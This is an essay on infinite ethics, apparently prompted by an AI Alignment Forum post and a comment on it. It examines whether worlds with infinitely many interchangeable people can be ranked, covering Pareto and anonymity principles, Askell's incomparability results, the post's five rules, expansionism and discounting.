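# Do agents need preferences over worlds with infinitely many interchangeable people?

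## What is being asked, and where was it asked?

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, or with a future that never ends. Finite worlds can be compared by adding up how well each life goes and favouring the world with the bigger total. In an infinite world, that sum usually has no finite value. If every life is worth 1 in one world and 2 in another, both sums are infinite. The standard theory of sums has only one positive infinity, so the totals are equal even though everyone is better off in the second world. Economists met this problem when they asked how much to save for an endless series of later generations. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, by the philosopher Amanda Askell (2018), says that this literature arguably began with a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. Cosmology gives another reason to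 study the problem because, as Askell points out, measurements of the curvature of the observable universe are consistent with infinite space and infinitely many inhabitants.

The separate question of whether anyone needs to solve the problem came up on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. A post there, written in collaboration with Askell, begins with two worlds, here called Alternating and Thinning. Each number in the table measures how well one person's life goes.

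| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Thinning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

Alternating and Thinning contain the same lives, assigned to different people, although Alternating looks better. In Alternating, 50 of the first hundred people and 500,000 of the first million have a life at 1, against 13 and 1,413 in Thinning. The people whose lives differ between the worlds fall into two groups. Numbers 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and so on have 1 in Alternating and 0 in Thinning, and numbers 6, 10, 28, 36, 66 and so on have the reverse. Both groups are infinite, so their members can pair off and trade lives, 5 with 6, 7 with 10, 9 with 28, 11 with 36, and so on forever, while everybody else keeps the life they had. These trades turn each world into the other.

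Persons 6 and 10 do worse in Alternating, so this is not a case where some people gain and nobody loses. The case for Alternating is its density, the share of good lives as one reads along the list, which depends on how someone wrote the list. One way of counting that respects density is in *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025), which sums infinite series with hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that contains many different infinite values. If ω stands for 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the odd numbers get a size of about ω/2 and the square numbers, which grow sparser, only about √ω. The same method would give Alternating a total of about ω/2 and Thinning roughly √(2ω), which is far less. Counting by pairing off, as in Georg Cantor's set theory, gives the good lives in both worlds the same size. Ord regards neither way of counting as more correct. But his sums run through the utilities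 in sequence, so they give a reason to prefer Alternating only if the order 1, 2, 3, … matters.

### The terms

An infinite world here is a possible world with countably infinitely many people, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving anyone out. Being able to number them doesn't make the numbers significant. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) start from an infinite set of individuals with no assumed order, and treat a world as a function from individuals to real numbers. The number a world assigns to a person is that person's utility, or how well their life goes. For example, "Person 1 has utility 7 and everyone else has 0" fully describes a world in this sense.

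Utility here belongs to people, not to years or generations, and the difference matters. In an example from Askell, the same people will live either way, but they can arrive three to a generation with a utility of 1 each, or one to a generation with a utility of 2 each. The first schedule has more utility in every generation, 3 against 2, yet every person is better off under the second. Jonsson (2021) recalls a starker case due to Cain, in which total utility is negative at all times although each person has a life worth living. In a finite world, the order of addition doesn't change the total, so nobody has to choose between adding by person and adding by generation.

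A permutation reshuffles a world's utilities among the same people. If three people have utilities 5, 2 and 0, then 0, 2 and 5 is a permutation of that world. But 4, 3 and 0 is not, although its total is the same, because the levels have changed. The trade between Alternating and Thinning is a permutation that changes the utilities of infinitely many people.

Individuals are symmetric, or interchangeable, if no position, order or weight distinguishes them when worlds are ranked. People in a queue are not symmetric if it matters who stands at the front, but the same people are symmetric if they are treated like names in a hat. This is an assumption about what counts in comparing worlds, so people can still differ in height, language and address. Askell defends something close to it when she observes that agents "come in no natural order", unless one claims that birth order has moral significance,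 which she finds quite implausible. If she is right, the list that made Alternating look better carries no moral information, and we should set aside the impression it gave unless something else supports it.

An agent's preference relation holds between two worlds *w* and *v*, written *w* ≽ *v*, when the agent considers *w* at least as good as *v*. Theorists normally require the relation to be reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if *w* is at least as good as *v*, and *v* as *u*, then *w* is at least as good as *u*). If *w* ≽ *v* but not *v* ≽ *w*, then *w* is better. If both hold, the worlds are equally good, and if neither holds, they are incomparable.

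Incomparability differs from a tie because improving one of two tied worlds makes it the better one, while incomparable worlds can stay incomparable. Suppose a very cautious judge calls one world better than another only when some people are better off in it and no one is worse off, and calls two worlds equal only when every person fares the same in both. In the first world, a million people have utility 1 and everyone else has 0. In the second, just one person, from outside the million, has 1 and everyone else has 0. The judge cannot rank these worlds, because the million are better off in the first and the one person is better off in the second. Goodman and Lederman use a case of this kind to show how weak such a ranking is. If someone other than that one person is also raised from 0 to 1 in the first world, the two worlds remain incomparable.

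In a complete ranking, any two worlds are either equally good or one is better than the other. Ranking three-person worlds by total utility is complete because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. The cautious judge's ranking is incomplete, even for three people.

A lottery is a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. For example, a fair coin that brings about Alternating on heads and Thinning on tails is a lottery. In it, persons 5 and 6 each have a 50% chance of a life at 1, and person 1 is certain to have a life at 1. Nobody knows for certain which world an act will produce, so people actually choose between lotteries, and a ranking of worlds must be extended to lotteries before it can guide a choice.

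### The comment

The post proposed five rules for ranking worlds of this kind. A commenter replied that it was an open question whether we "have or need to have preferences" at all when the people in a world are symmetric and countably infinite.

The commenter added that such worlds also cause problems for anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about what to expect to observe given that one is some observer among many. A framework that could answer "what do you expect to happen?", the commenter suggested, could probably answer ethical questions too. The opening example shows the parallel. Someone who lives in Alternating and does not know her own number might put her chance of a life at 1 at one half, but that figure would come from the order of the list.

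The commenter thought the exercise might be worthwhile anyway, but doubted that it was particularly relevant to AI alignment. In their view, hoping to work out our values in advance is already "giving up the game", and so is assuming a structure for value that could do harm if the assumption is wrong about infinite cases. Assuming a structure means making a claim about the form of value before anyone knows its content, for example that value is a sum over people or that it has an upper bound.

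The commenter rightly called these reasons orthogonal. Someone with firm and complete preferences over infinite worlds could still think it a mistake to build them into a machine, and someone without such preferences could think it harmless to build in a guess. But the remark is slightly in tension with itself, because if a wrong assumption about infinite cases can later cause harm, those cases matter at least as a source of error, even to someone who doesn't plan to solve them.

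### Having a preference and needing one

The comment uses both "have" and "need", which call for different evidence. Whether people have preferences over infinite worlds depends on their attitudes, while whether they need them depends on what a task requires, such as making a decision or designing an agent that will make decisions.

People do have some preferences over worlds with infinitely many interchangeable people. Given a choice between a world in which everyone flourishes and one in which everyone is in torment, with infinitely many people in both, hardly anyone would decide by tossing a coin. This preference doesn't depend on a hidden order, because reshuffling a world where all lives are alike leaves it unchanged. The reasonable doubt is about how far such preferences extend, and resolving it would mean identifying the pairs of worlds on which people have a stable view.

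We can check whether someone's verdict is stable by relisting the people, so that Thinning reads 1, 0, 1, 0, … and Alternating reads as the sparse one, and asking again. Anyone whose verdict flips was judging the list, and anyone who keeps the same verdict must explain what it rests on if the people really are interchangeable. Probably many would end up with no view. We can then test whether they consider the worlds tied by making one person in Thinning slightly better off and asking whether they now prefer Thinning. If they don't, they lack a preference between the two original worlds rather than being indifferent.

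People may also have preferences that they have never noticed, because they accept general principles with consequences for pairs they have never considered. This opens a second route to an answer, through argument instead of introspection. It may well lead to less preference. Askell defends four principles, each of them attractive, and derives from them that most infinite worlds are incomparable. A person who accepts all four and follows the derivation has found out that, by her own standards, she has no ranking of most such pairs. (Askell's subject is which world is *better*, which some philosophers take to be a fact whether or not anyone cares about it. On that view a person without a preference might be missing something. The comment was about preferences, and having one is a fact about the person.)

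To show that agents need to rank infinite worlds to make decisions, one would have to find a choice somebody could actually face in which the options lead with some probability to infinite worlds and the comparisons already available do not settle what to do. To show the opposite, one would have to argue that those comparisons always suffice, or that the infinite part of the world is the same whatever one does and so can be ignored. The question cannot be dismissed because an infinite universe is unlikely. Askell argues that many of the problems affect decisions even when the chooser's credence in infinitely many agents is extremely low, since a lottery can contain an infinite world at any probability above zero. The worry also does not seem limited to utilitarians. *On infinite ethics* calls it "everyone's problem", and Askell also finds puzzles for non-consequentialist theories, on which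 the rightness of an act does not depend only on its outcome.

The standard is different for design, where one would have to show that nobody can specify an agent's aims without taking a stand on infinite cases, or that people take one without noticing. Ord gives some reason to suspect that people do this without noticing. Theorists who want to avoid infinite totals often cap utility or discount the future, and he objects that these workarounds change how one ranks alternatives even in finite cases. A designer who capped utility for mathematical convenience would then have changed the agent's ordinary choices because of worlds that perhaps no one had any view about.

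Whether people have a preference between two infinite worlds is a separate question from whether they will ever need one. Nearly everyone prefers universal flourishing to universal torment, though perhaps nobody will ever face that choice. It would be more awkward if a real decision depended on a pair of infinite worlds about which people had no preference. Examining their own attitudes more closely would not help them, because there would be no preference to find. They would have to make one up or act without one, and Askell concluded in 2018 that there was no satisfactory framework for ethical decisions between incomparable outcomes.

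## Can worlds of interchangeable people be ranked?

Whether two infinite worlds are incomparable depends on the requirements a ranking must satisfy. Two requirements seem reasonable when people are interchangeable. Under Pareto, one world is better than another if some people are better off in it and no one is worse off. Under Anonymity, permuting welfare levels among the people in a world leaves it equally good. These requirements are consistent in finite worlds but contradict each other in infinite ones.

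### A relabelling that is also an improvement

Suppose a world has one person for each integer (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). Everyone numbered above 0 has a utility of 1, and everyone else has 0. In a second world, each person has the utility that the person one place higher had in the first.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
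| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Every utility passes to exactly one other person, so the second world is a permutation of the first and, by Anonymity, equally good. But person 0 is better off in the second world and no one is worse off, so by Pareto it is better, and no ranking can satisfy both principles.

*Hare on Infinite Worlds* (2016), a blog post about an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare, contains nearly the same case, with utilities of 2 and 1. Askell gives a version in which each person's utility equals their number, so the shift makes everyone better off by 1. The conflict therefore remains even if we weaken Pareto to cover only cases where everyone gains.

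Most theorists have kept Pareto and weakened Anonymity. Finite Anonymity, which covers only permutations that move finitely many people, cannot conflict with Pareto. Such a permutation leaves the total utility of the people it moves unchanged, so if one of them gains, another loses.

But finite Anonymity also allows rankings that are far from impartial. Askell reports an example from Luc Lauwers of a rule that ranks worlds only by the number that the even-numbered people's utilities converge to. The worlds 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5, 1, 5, 1, … both get the value 1, although every odd-numbered person has 0 in the first and 5 in the second. The rule satisfies finite Anonymity because rearranging finitely many utilities doesn't change the number that the even-numbered ones converge to.

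Hare gives a reason to think that a benevolent person can't easily dismiss the wider principle either. Such a person prefers Pareto improvements, which are better for some people and worse for none. Hare also holds that anyone could have been very slightly different and still have been the same person. We can then get from one world to another through a long series of Pareto improvements in which people gradually change until they fill one another's roles. If preferences are transitive, the benevolent person must prefer the end of the series to the beginning. In an infinite world the series can end with a world exactly like the first, as in the shift above, so she would have to prefer a world to itself. One could reply that we should care about individuals only because the world may be finite, but Hare thinks this is too fragile a basis for good will. The argument relies on transitivity across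 a very long chain of small steps, and people have doubted such arguments elsewhere in ethics.

### Moving people in both worlds at once

For interchangeable people, the more natural principle is Permutation Invariance, which says that applying the same permutation to two worlds never changes how they compare. Under Anonymity, only the collection of utilities counts, so person 0's gain in the table above makes no difference. Under Permutation Invariance, that gain can count, as long as the same gain to person 17 would count just as much. Goodman and Lederman illustrate this with the cautious judge's ranking, which satisfies Permutation Invariance but violates Anonymity because it ranks the shifted world above the original. Lauwers's rule violates Permutation Invariance. If every odd-numbered person trades places with the next even-numbered one in both of his worlds, the worlds' values change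 from 1 and 1 to 0 and 5.

Permutation Invariance is compatible with Pareto, but together they leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Suppose worlds A and C each give every person either 1 or 0. Infinitely many people have 1 only in A, infinitely many only in C, infinitely many in both, and infinitely many in neither. The pattern in the table repeats every four people.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
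|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| A with person 4 raised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Suppose A is better than C. Swapping person 1 with 2, 5 with 6, 9 with 10, and so on turns A into C and C into A, so by Permutation Invariance C is also better than A, which is impossible. The same swap shows that C can't be better than A. The two worlds are therefore equally good or incomparable.

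Now suppose A and C are equally good, and put some of the people in a line: …, 12, 8, 4, 1, 5, 9, …. Everyone to the left of person 1 has 0 in both worlds. Person 1 and everyone to the right have 1 in A and 0 in C. In both worlds, give each person in the line the utility of the person to their right. In A this is the same shift as before, and it only raises person 4 from 0 to 1. In C it changes nothing, because everyone in the line has 0. So by Permutation Invariance, A with person 4 raised is also exactly as good as C. By transitivity, it is then exactly as good as A, but by Pareto it is better than A. So A and C can't be equally good, which means they are incomparable.

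Alternating and Thinning, the worlds the forum post began with, fit this description. Besides the two groups who can trade lives, infinitely many people have 1 in both worlds (numbers 1, 3, 15, 21 and so on), and infinitely many have 0 in both (2, 4, 8, 12 and so on). Anyone who accepts Pareto, transitivity and Permutation Invariance therefore cannot rank the two worlds, even if Alternating looks better.

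Goodman and Lederman, who credit the result to Askell, prove it by lowering someone instead of raising someone. Their version shows that only the two groups whose lives differ between the worlds have to be infinite. In one world, the odd-numbered people have 1 and everyone else has 0. In the other, the even-numbered people have 1 and everyone else has 0. If these mirror-image worlds tied, lowering person 1 to 0 in the odd world would make it worse than the even world. But swapping the remaining odd-numbered people with the even-numbered ones turns each world into the other, so the lowered world would also have to be better. This contradiction rules out a tie, so the mirror-image worlds are incomparable too.

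When the only utilities are 0 and 1, a ranking that satisfies both principles can compare two worlds only if finitely many people are better off in one of them than in the other. Goodman and Lederman proved that comparing such worlds by the sum of the differences in each person's utility makes every comparison the principles allow.

### Askell's four axioms

Goodman and Lederman's worlds only assign utilities to people. Possible worlds also have places, times and histories, and Askell's axioms are meant to rule out using these to settle the comparison. Two of the axioms are Pareto and transitivity. The third, her Permutation Principle, is that for any two worlds and any way of reassigning people to the roles in them, there is another pair of worlds that differs from the first only by that reassignment. The fourth, Qualitativeness, is that a comparison never depends on which particular people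 fill the roles. So when people swap roles in her proofs, they take over each other's locations and surroundings as well as utilities.

Her method also works when people have many different levels of utility. Let P and Q contain the same three infinite groups of people. The groups have utilities 1, 3 and 7 respectively in P, and 7, 4 and 1 in Q. Splitting the first group into two infinite halves and reassigning the roles gives a duplicate pair, P′ and Q′.

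| World | Group 1, first half | Group 1, second half | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Q′ | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

In both pairs, infinitely many people go from 1 to 7, infinitely many from 3 to 4 and infinitely many from 7 to 1, so if P is at least as good as Q, then P′ is at least as good as Q′. But by Pareto, Q is better than P′ and Q′ is better than P. Q would then be better than P′, which is at least as good as Q′, which is better than P, which is at least as good as Q. That would make Q better than itself, so P is not at least as good as Q. Splitting the third group instead shows that Q is not at least as good as P. The infinitely many people in the middle group are better off in Q, but this isn't enough to make Q better.

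Askell calls the resulting incomparability "ubiquitous" and uses a game to explain why. Two players each toss a fair coin, and a player wins the round if their own coin lands heads and the other lands tails. After infinitely many rounds, we would expect each player to have won infinitely often. Similarly, if chance decided how well each person fared in two worlds, we would expect infinitely many people to be better off in each world than in the other. This reasoning applies to pairs of worlds picked at random. Two possible results of one person's act may be much more alike, so the game doesn't show how often a chooser would face incomparable worlds.

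Askell responds by keeping the four axioms and giving up completeness, after considering what would follow from dropping any of them. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" might not be transitive, because different considerations could matter in different comparisons. For example, the spacing of happy people might count except where Pareto applies. Askell replies that once we see the clash with Pareto, the spacing stops seeming important. She also cites John Broome's argument that "better" is the comparative of "good", and that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic.

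One objection to the Permutation Principle is that a person could not have had different ancestors, so some of the rearranged worlds are impossible. Askell answers that we do compare impossible worlds. If we judge that a world where John is happy is better than one where he is miserable, we don't take back that judgement when we learn that he has different parents in the second. If we dropped Qualitativeness, a comparison could depend on whether the people included Obama himself or an exact duplicate of him.

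The case against Pareto draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that the quality of experiences may matter more than whose experiences they are. If he is right, we have less reason to accept a principle about persons, such as Pareto. But Askell points out that a similar principle about experiences would probably leave even more worlds incomparable, because it could rank two worlds only if no experience were worse in the better one.

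Some of these options are unavailable if the question is about interchangeable people. Someone who cares whether Obama is among the happy does not regard people as interchangeable, so dropping Qualitativeness changes the question. Doubts about ancestry also don't arise for worlds that are only assignments of utilities. The remaining options are to give up transitivity, Pareto or completeness. Completeness looks like the easiest to give up, since people often lack a preference between two things and it is hard to see why infinite worlds should be an exception. Agents who give it up can also still prefer universal flourishing to universal torment, since Pareto ranks those worlds if the same people live in both.

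### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Economists have mostly worked with finite Anonymity, and Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both that weaker principle and Pareto. But Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no such ranking has a numerical representation, meaning that nobody can assign a real number to each world so that better worlds always get higher numbers and equally good worlds get the same one. Economists already knew this for continuous rankings, in which, roughly, tiny changes in utilities never make a large difference, but Basu and Mitra proved it without assuming continuity.

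We can see why by using worlds where each person's utility is either 0 or 1. Suppose each person is labelled with a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every such fraction is used. For each real number *t* between 0 and 1, world *t* gives 1 to the people whose labels are below *t* and 0 to everyone else. World *t*-plus is the same, except that one more person gets 1. By Pareto, *t*-plus is better than *t*, so its number must be higher, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

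Now take a smaller real number, *s*. World *t* is better than *s*-plus, because infinitely many people have labels between *s* and *t*, and they all have 1 in *t*, while *s*-plus has just one extra person at 1. (If that person's label isn't below *t*, they can trade utilities with someone whose label lies between *s* and *t*. By finite Anonymity this makes *s*-plus no better or worse, and then Pareto applies.) The gap for *s* therefore lies entirely below the gap for *t*, so every real number between 0 and 1 needs its own gap on the number line, separate from all the others. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, and there are only countably many fractions, so there can be only countably many gaps. But there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1, so they can't all have their own gap.

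The lack of a numerical representation does not by itself rule out a complete ranking. Someone who ranks jobs by salary, and uses commute length only to break exact ties, has a clear and complete ranking. If salary and commute length can both vary continuously, that ranking has no numerical representation either.

A more serious problem is that nobody can describe the ranking. Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 proved that any complete ranking satisfying Pareto and finite Anonymity depends on the axiom of choice, the assumption in set theory that one can make infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. We can therefore prove that such a ranking exists, but nobody can state one explicitly. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) concludes that policy makers cannot use such a ranking. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity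 and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) studies a weaker form of Pareto and finds that the ranking either has an explicit formula or offers a policy maker no "actionable information". A ranking without a formula is no more help to someone trying to work out what they prefer. It is hard to see how a person could have a preference that nobody could state, teach or check a choice against.

These rankings satisfy finite Anonymity, but they would not treat everyone as interchangeable even if someone could write them down. The proof about A and C shows that every complete, transitive ranking that satisfies Pareto violates Permutation Invariance.

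An explicit and fully anonymous ranking becomes possible if Pareto is weak enough. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) uses a weakened Pareto condition, which says that a world is better if no one is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. Suppose the possible utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under the paper's rule, the world with fewer people at 1 is better. If the numbers at 1 are equal, the rule compares the numbers at 2, and so on upwards, stopping at the first level that contains infinitely many people. The rule is complete, has a numerical representation, and satisfies Anonymity for all permutations.

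But the verdicts are hard to accept. A world with two people at 1 and everyone else at 2 is better than a world with three people at 1 and everyone else at 5. A world with infinitely many people at 1 is only as good as a world where everyone is at 1, however well off its other people are. If the levels are 0 and 1, Alternating and Thinning tie with each other and with a world where everyone has 0.

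Dubey and Laguzzi also proved that a numerical ranking of this sort exists only if the possible utilities contain no copy of the integers, that is, no series of levels that goes on forever both upwards and downwards. The numbers between 0 and 1 do contain one: …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. If one person has each of these utilities and everybody moves up a step, everybody gains, yet the new world is a permutation of the old one. So if utility can vary continuously, whether or not its range is finite, full Anonymity rules out even the principle that a world is better when everyone in it is better off.

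### The forum post's five rules

The forum post proposed rules that satisfy full Anonymity, so they must violate Pareto in some cases. It assumed all utilities lie within a finite range and considered only acts that change people's utilities without creating or removing anyone. It called an act an unambiguous gain if infinitely many people gain more than some fixed amount and, for any loss, however small, only finitely many people lose that much. An unambiguous loss is the reverse.

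Suppose world A has infinitely many people at each of the levels 4, 3 and 0, and world B has infinitely many at each of 4, 2 and 0. A looks better, and raising everyone at 2 in B to 3 produces it. But B can also become a world with infinitely many people at 4, 3 and 0 through a change that benefits nobody. Everyone at 2 drops to 0, and infinitely many of the people at 4 drop to 3, while infinitely many stay at 4. (The post describes this loss as lowering the people at 3, but B has nobody at 3, so it must mean the people at 2.) By Pareto, the first change produces a better world than B and the second a worse one, although the two resulting worlds are permutations of each other.

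The post summarises an act by its signature, a pair of numbers (*k*, *k*′). The upper limit of the changes in utility is *k* and the lower limit is −*k*′, ignoring exceptions that involve only finitely many people. The post gives the lower limit as −*k*. This must be a slip, because it would make the largest gain and the largest loss equal in every act. With the correction, raising people from 2 to 3 has the signature (1, 0), and the act that harms people has the signature (0, 2).

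Because people can move in and out of the intermediate levels so freely, the post's rules depend only on the extremes. The top of a world is the highest utility level with infinitely many people at it or arbitrarily close to it, and the bottom is the lowest such level. The middle is the point halfway between them. Reshuffling the people changes none of the three. In the examples below, "0 to 10" means a bottom of 0 and a top of 10.

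| Rule | A world is better than another if | Worse world | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its bottom is above the other's top | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | its top and bottom are at least as high as the other's, and one of them is higher | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | its bottom is above the other's middle | 0 to 10 | 6 to 8 |
| 3′ | its middle is above the other's top | 2 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| 4 | its middle is above the other's middle | 2 to 6 | 0 to 10 |

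Rule 4 gives a complete ranking, with a tie whenever two middles are equal, and it agrees with the other rules wherever they rank two worlds. The post derives it from rules 3 and 3′ by adding a world in between. In the last row the middles are 4 and 5, so the added world has everyone at 4.5. This world is better than the world from 2 to 6 by rule 3, and worse than the world from 0 to 10 by rule 3′. By transitivity, the world from 0 to 10 is better than the world from 2 to 6, which matches rule 4.

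The signatures suggest a reason to care about the middle. Any act that turns the 2-to-6 world into the 0-to-10 world must raise infinitely many people from about 6 or lower to about 10, a gain of at least about 4 each. It must also lower infinitely many people from about 2 or higher to about 0, a loss of at least about 2 each. Under rule 4 the new world is better because the unavoidable gain per person is larger than the unavoidable loss. How many people gain or lose doesn't matter, as long as there are infinitely many of both.

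None of the rules ranks a Pareto improvement below the world it improves on, but they often fail to rank it higher. Suppose persons 2, 6, 10 and so on in Alternating rise from 0 to 1. Infinitely many people gain and no one loses, but infinitely many others still have 0, so the bottom stays at 0 and the top at 1. Rule 4 ranks the two worlds equally, and the other rules don't rank them at all. The same happens if everyone starts at 0 and person *n* moves up to 1/*n*. Everyone gains, but only finitely many people gain more than any given amount, so the top and bottom both stay at 0.

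Rule 4 also ignores harm to finitely many people. If everyone has 1 and a billion people fall to −100, the top and bottom stay at 1, so rule 4 ranks the two worlds as equal. Nobody gains, so this isn't a case of an infinite gain outweighing a finite loss, which some would accept. An earlier entry on average utility, from the same blog as *Hare on Infinite Worlds*, considered a midpoint rule and raised the same problem, that finite changes get "washed out". The entry suggested breaking ties by the sum of differences, which would make the billion people's loss count. But this gives up full Anonymity, because the sum of differences ranks the shift in the first table as an improvement.

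Rule 1 is hard to disagree with, because whenever it ranks one world above another, all but finitely many people are better off in the higher-ranked world by some fixed amount. The other rules can favour a world in which infinitely many people are worse off. For example, suppose the worse world in the row for rule 2 has people only at 0 and 2. The people at 0 could rise to 3 while everyone at 2 falls to 1.

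It is also unclear why the middle should be halfway. The blog entry compares a world with infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at 4 to a world with everyone at 3. Under the midpoint rule, the two worlds tie. According to the entry, this assumes that the people at 2 and 4 come in equal proportions, but infinite groups have no such proportions. Any proportion, like the density of good lives in Alternating, would come from the order in which people are listed.

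## Does it help to give people a place or an order?

Alternating looked better than Thinning because its good lives appear more often in the list. We could trust that impression and hold that where or when people live matters when we compare worlds. People would then no longer be interchangeable, so Permutation Invariance would fail, along with the proof that the two worlds are incomparable.

Positions make no difference if an act affects only finitely many people. If we can rescue either five people or one, and everyone else fares the same either way, rescuing the five comes out better whatever order we add up the differences in. Positions start to matter when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many others lose.

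### Totals inside growing regions

Expansionism compares worlds by adding up the utility inside a region as the region grows. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a version in 1997, and Hayden Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) defines the regions by positions in space and time. Each region contains everything within a distance *r* of a starting point, with distance measured in time as well as space. For each *r*, the difference between two worlds is the first world's utility inside the region minus the second's. The first world is better if, from every starting point, the difference becomes positive at some *r* and stays positive at every larger one. The worlds are equally good if the difference settles at exactly zero from every starting point.

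Suppose the people in Alternating and Thinning stand in a row, one metre apart, in numerical order. A region that grows from any point in the row will eventually reach person 1, and from then on it contains the first *n* people for some *n*. Among the first 100 people, the total is 50 in Alternating and 13 in Thinning. The totals are equal for the last time at person 6, where both are 3. Alternating has the higher total from person 7 onwards, so it is better.

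Now let the same people stand in a different order. Everyone keeps the utility they had in each world.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 28 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Thinning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Among the first 100 people in this row, Alternating has a total of 13 and Thinning has 50, so Thinning is now better. Reordering the people changed nobody's life in either world.

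Vallentyne and Kagan don't specify what kind of arrangement their principle should use. Ordering people by height or name would give even the first region an infinite total because, as Wilkinson points out, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people between 169 and 171 cm tall, and infinitely many called Xavier. Ordering them by position in space and time avoids this problem because a finite region can hold only a finite amount of value. Wilkinson also finds it far more plausible that position matters morally than that height does. He is right, but position could be more plausible than height and still be implausible.

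The method also has to identify the same position in two different worlds, which Wilkinson does through their shared past. Runnymede in 1215 is the same position in every world where Magna Carta was signed there, and a future position is the same in two worlds if it lies at the same distances from the same past events. No choice changes the past, so this works for the possible results of one person's choice. Positions can't be matched this way between worlds without a common history, but he thinks nobody will ever have to choose between those.

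### Counting places instead of people

Wilkinson's main argument for giving people places is a case in which infinitely many people stand in a line and we must let either every second or every fifth person die. Among the first hundred people, 50 die under the first option and 20 under the second. He thinks the second option is clearly better, and that this would be even more obvious if only every 99th person died. But persons 5, 15, 25 and so on die only under the second option, while infinitely many even-numbered people die only under the first. Anyone who applies Pareto to people and treats them as interchangeable must therefore consider the outcomes incomparable.

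Askell accepts that conclusion. Wilkinson thinks a moral theory may leave exotic pairs of worlds unranked, but not the options in choices that people actually face. He holds that we face something like the firing line whenever our acts affect endless later generations. He therefore applies Pareto to positions: a world is better if some positions in space and time contain more utility and none contain less. He has to give up Pareto for people, because the two principles conflict.

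Another of his cases shows a drawback of this. Infinitely many people stand in numerical order at a line dance, where the odd-numbered people have a utility of 1 and the even-numbered people have 0. In a second dance, each person has the same utility as in the first, but they stand in the order 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 8, 10, 12, 5, and so on, so that only every fourth position has a 1. By Pareto for positions, the first dance is better, although it is better for nobody. Now suppose everyone in the second dance is better off by 0.1. Every four positions then contain a total of 1.4, against 2 in the first dance. Under expansionism, the first dance is still better, even though it is now worse for every dancer.

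Askell objects that ethics is "concerned with people" and not particularly with how utility is spread over space and time. Wilkinson has some sympathy for this objection but finds widespread incomparability harder to accept.

He also denies that his view is partial. Impartiality requires indifference between benefiting one group and benefiting another of the same size. His view meets this requirement for finite groups, but whether it does for infinite groups depends on what "the same size" means. If two groups count as the same size whenever their members can be paired one to one, impartiality conflicts with Pareto, so he suggests using other measures of size, such as density.

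This is a good reply to someone who demands full Anonymity, which every defender of Pareto has to reject anyway. It is weaker against Permutation Invariance, which is compatible with Pareto. One can satisfy both by calling one group larger than another when it contains everyone in the other group and more. Wilkinson also mentions this measure, which ignores where people are. Density adds only information about positions, and the two sides disagree about whether that information matters. Wilkinson finds it a little strange to measure a set of people by density, since the size of the set could change when they move around.

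Even with positions, the simple rule often can't rank two options. Suppose a family will celebrate Christmas in the same house forever, and considers moving all future Christmases to another house, where they would enjoy them just as much. If the growing region starts near the old house, it reaches each lost celebration just before its replacement, so the total value of moving minus that of staying runs −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. If the region starts near the new house, the difference runs 1, 0, 1, 0. It never settles on one value, even if the houses are only a millimetre apart.

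In another of Wilkinson's cases, someone can save several lives by finishing a paper, but her choice also changes who will be conceived in later generations, with random effects that never end. The running difference between the outcomes is a random walk that starts at the benefit of the lives saved. With probability 1, it keeps returning to zero, so the rule can't rank the outcomes. Wilkinson replaces the rule with a stronger principle that he believes settles such cases.

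He also assumes a flat spacetime in which distances are the same for every observer, but in relativity distances depend on the observer. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* describes a further problem "of similar severity" for theories that add up value in a physically realistic setting.

### Discounting

Many economists avoid infinite totals by discounting, which gives people less weight the later they live. We could do the same with distance in space. Suppose each person on the list counts for 90% as much as the person before. Alternating then has a total of about 5.26 and Thinning about 3.24. If utilities stay within a finite range, every world gets a finite total, so the ranking is complete. It also satisfies Pareto, and anyone can calculate it.

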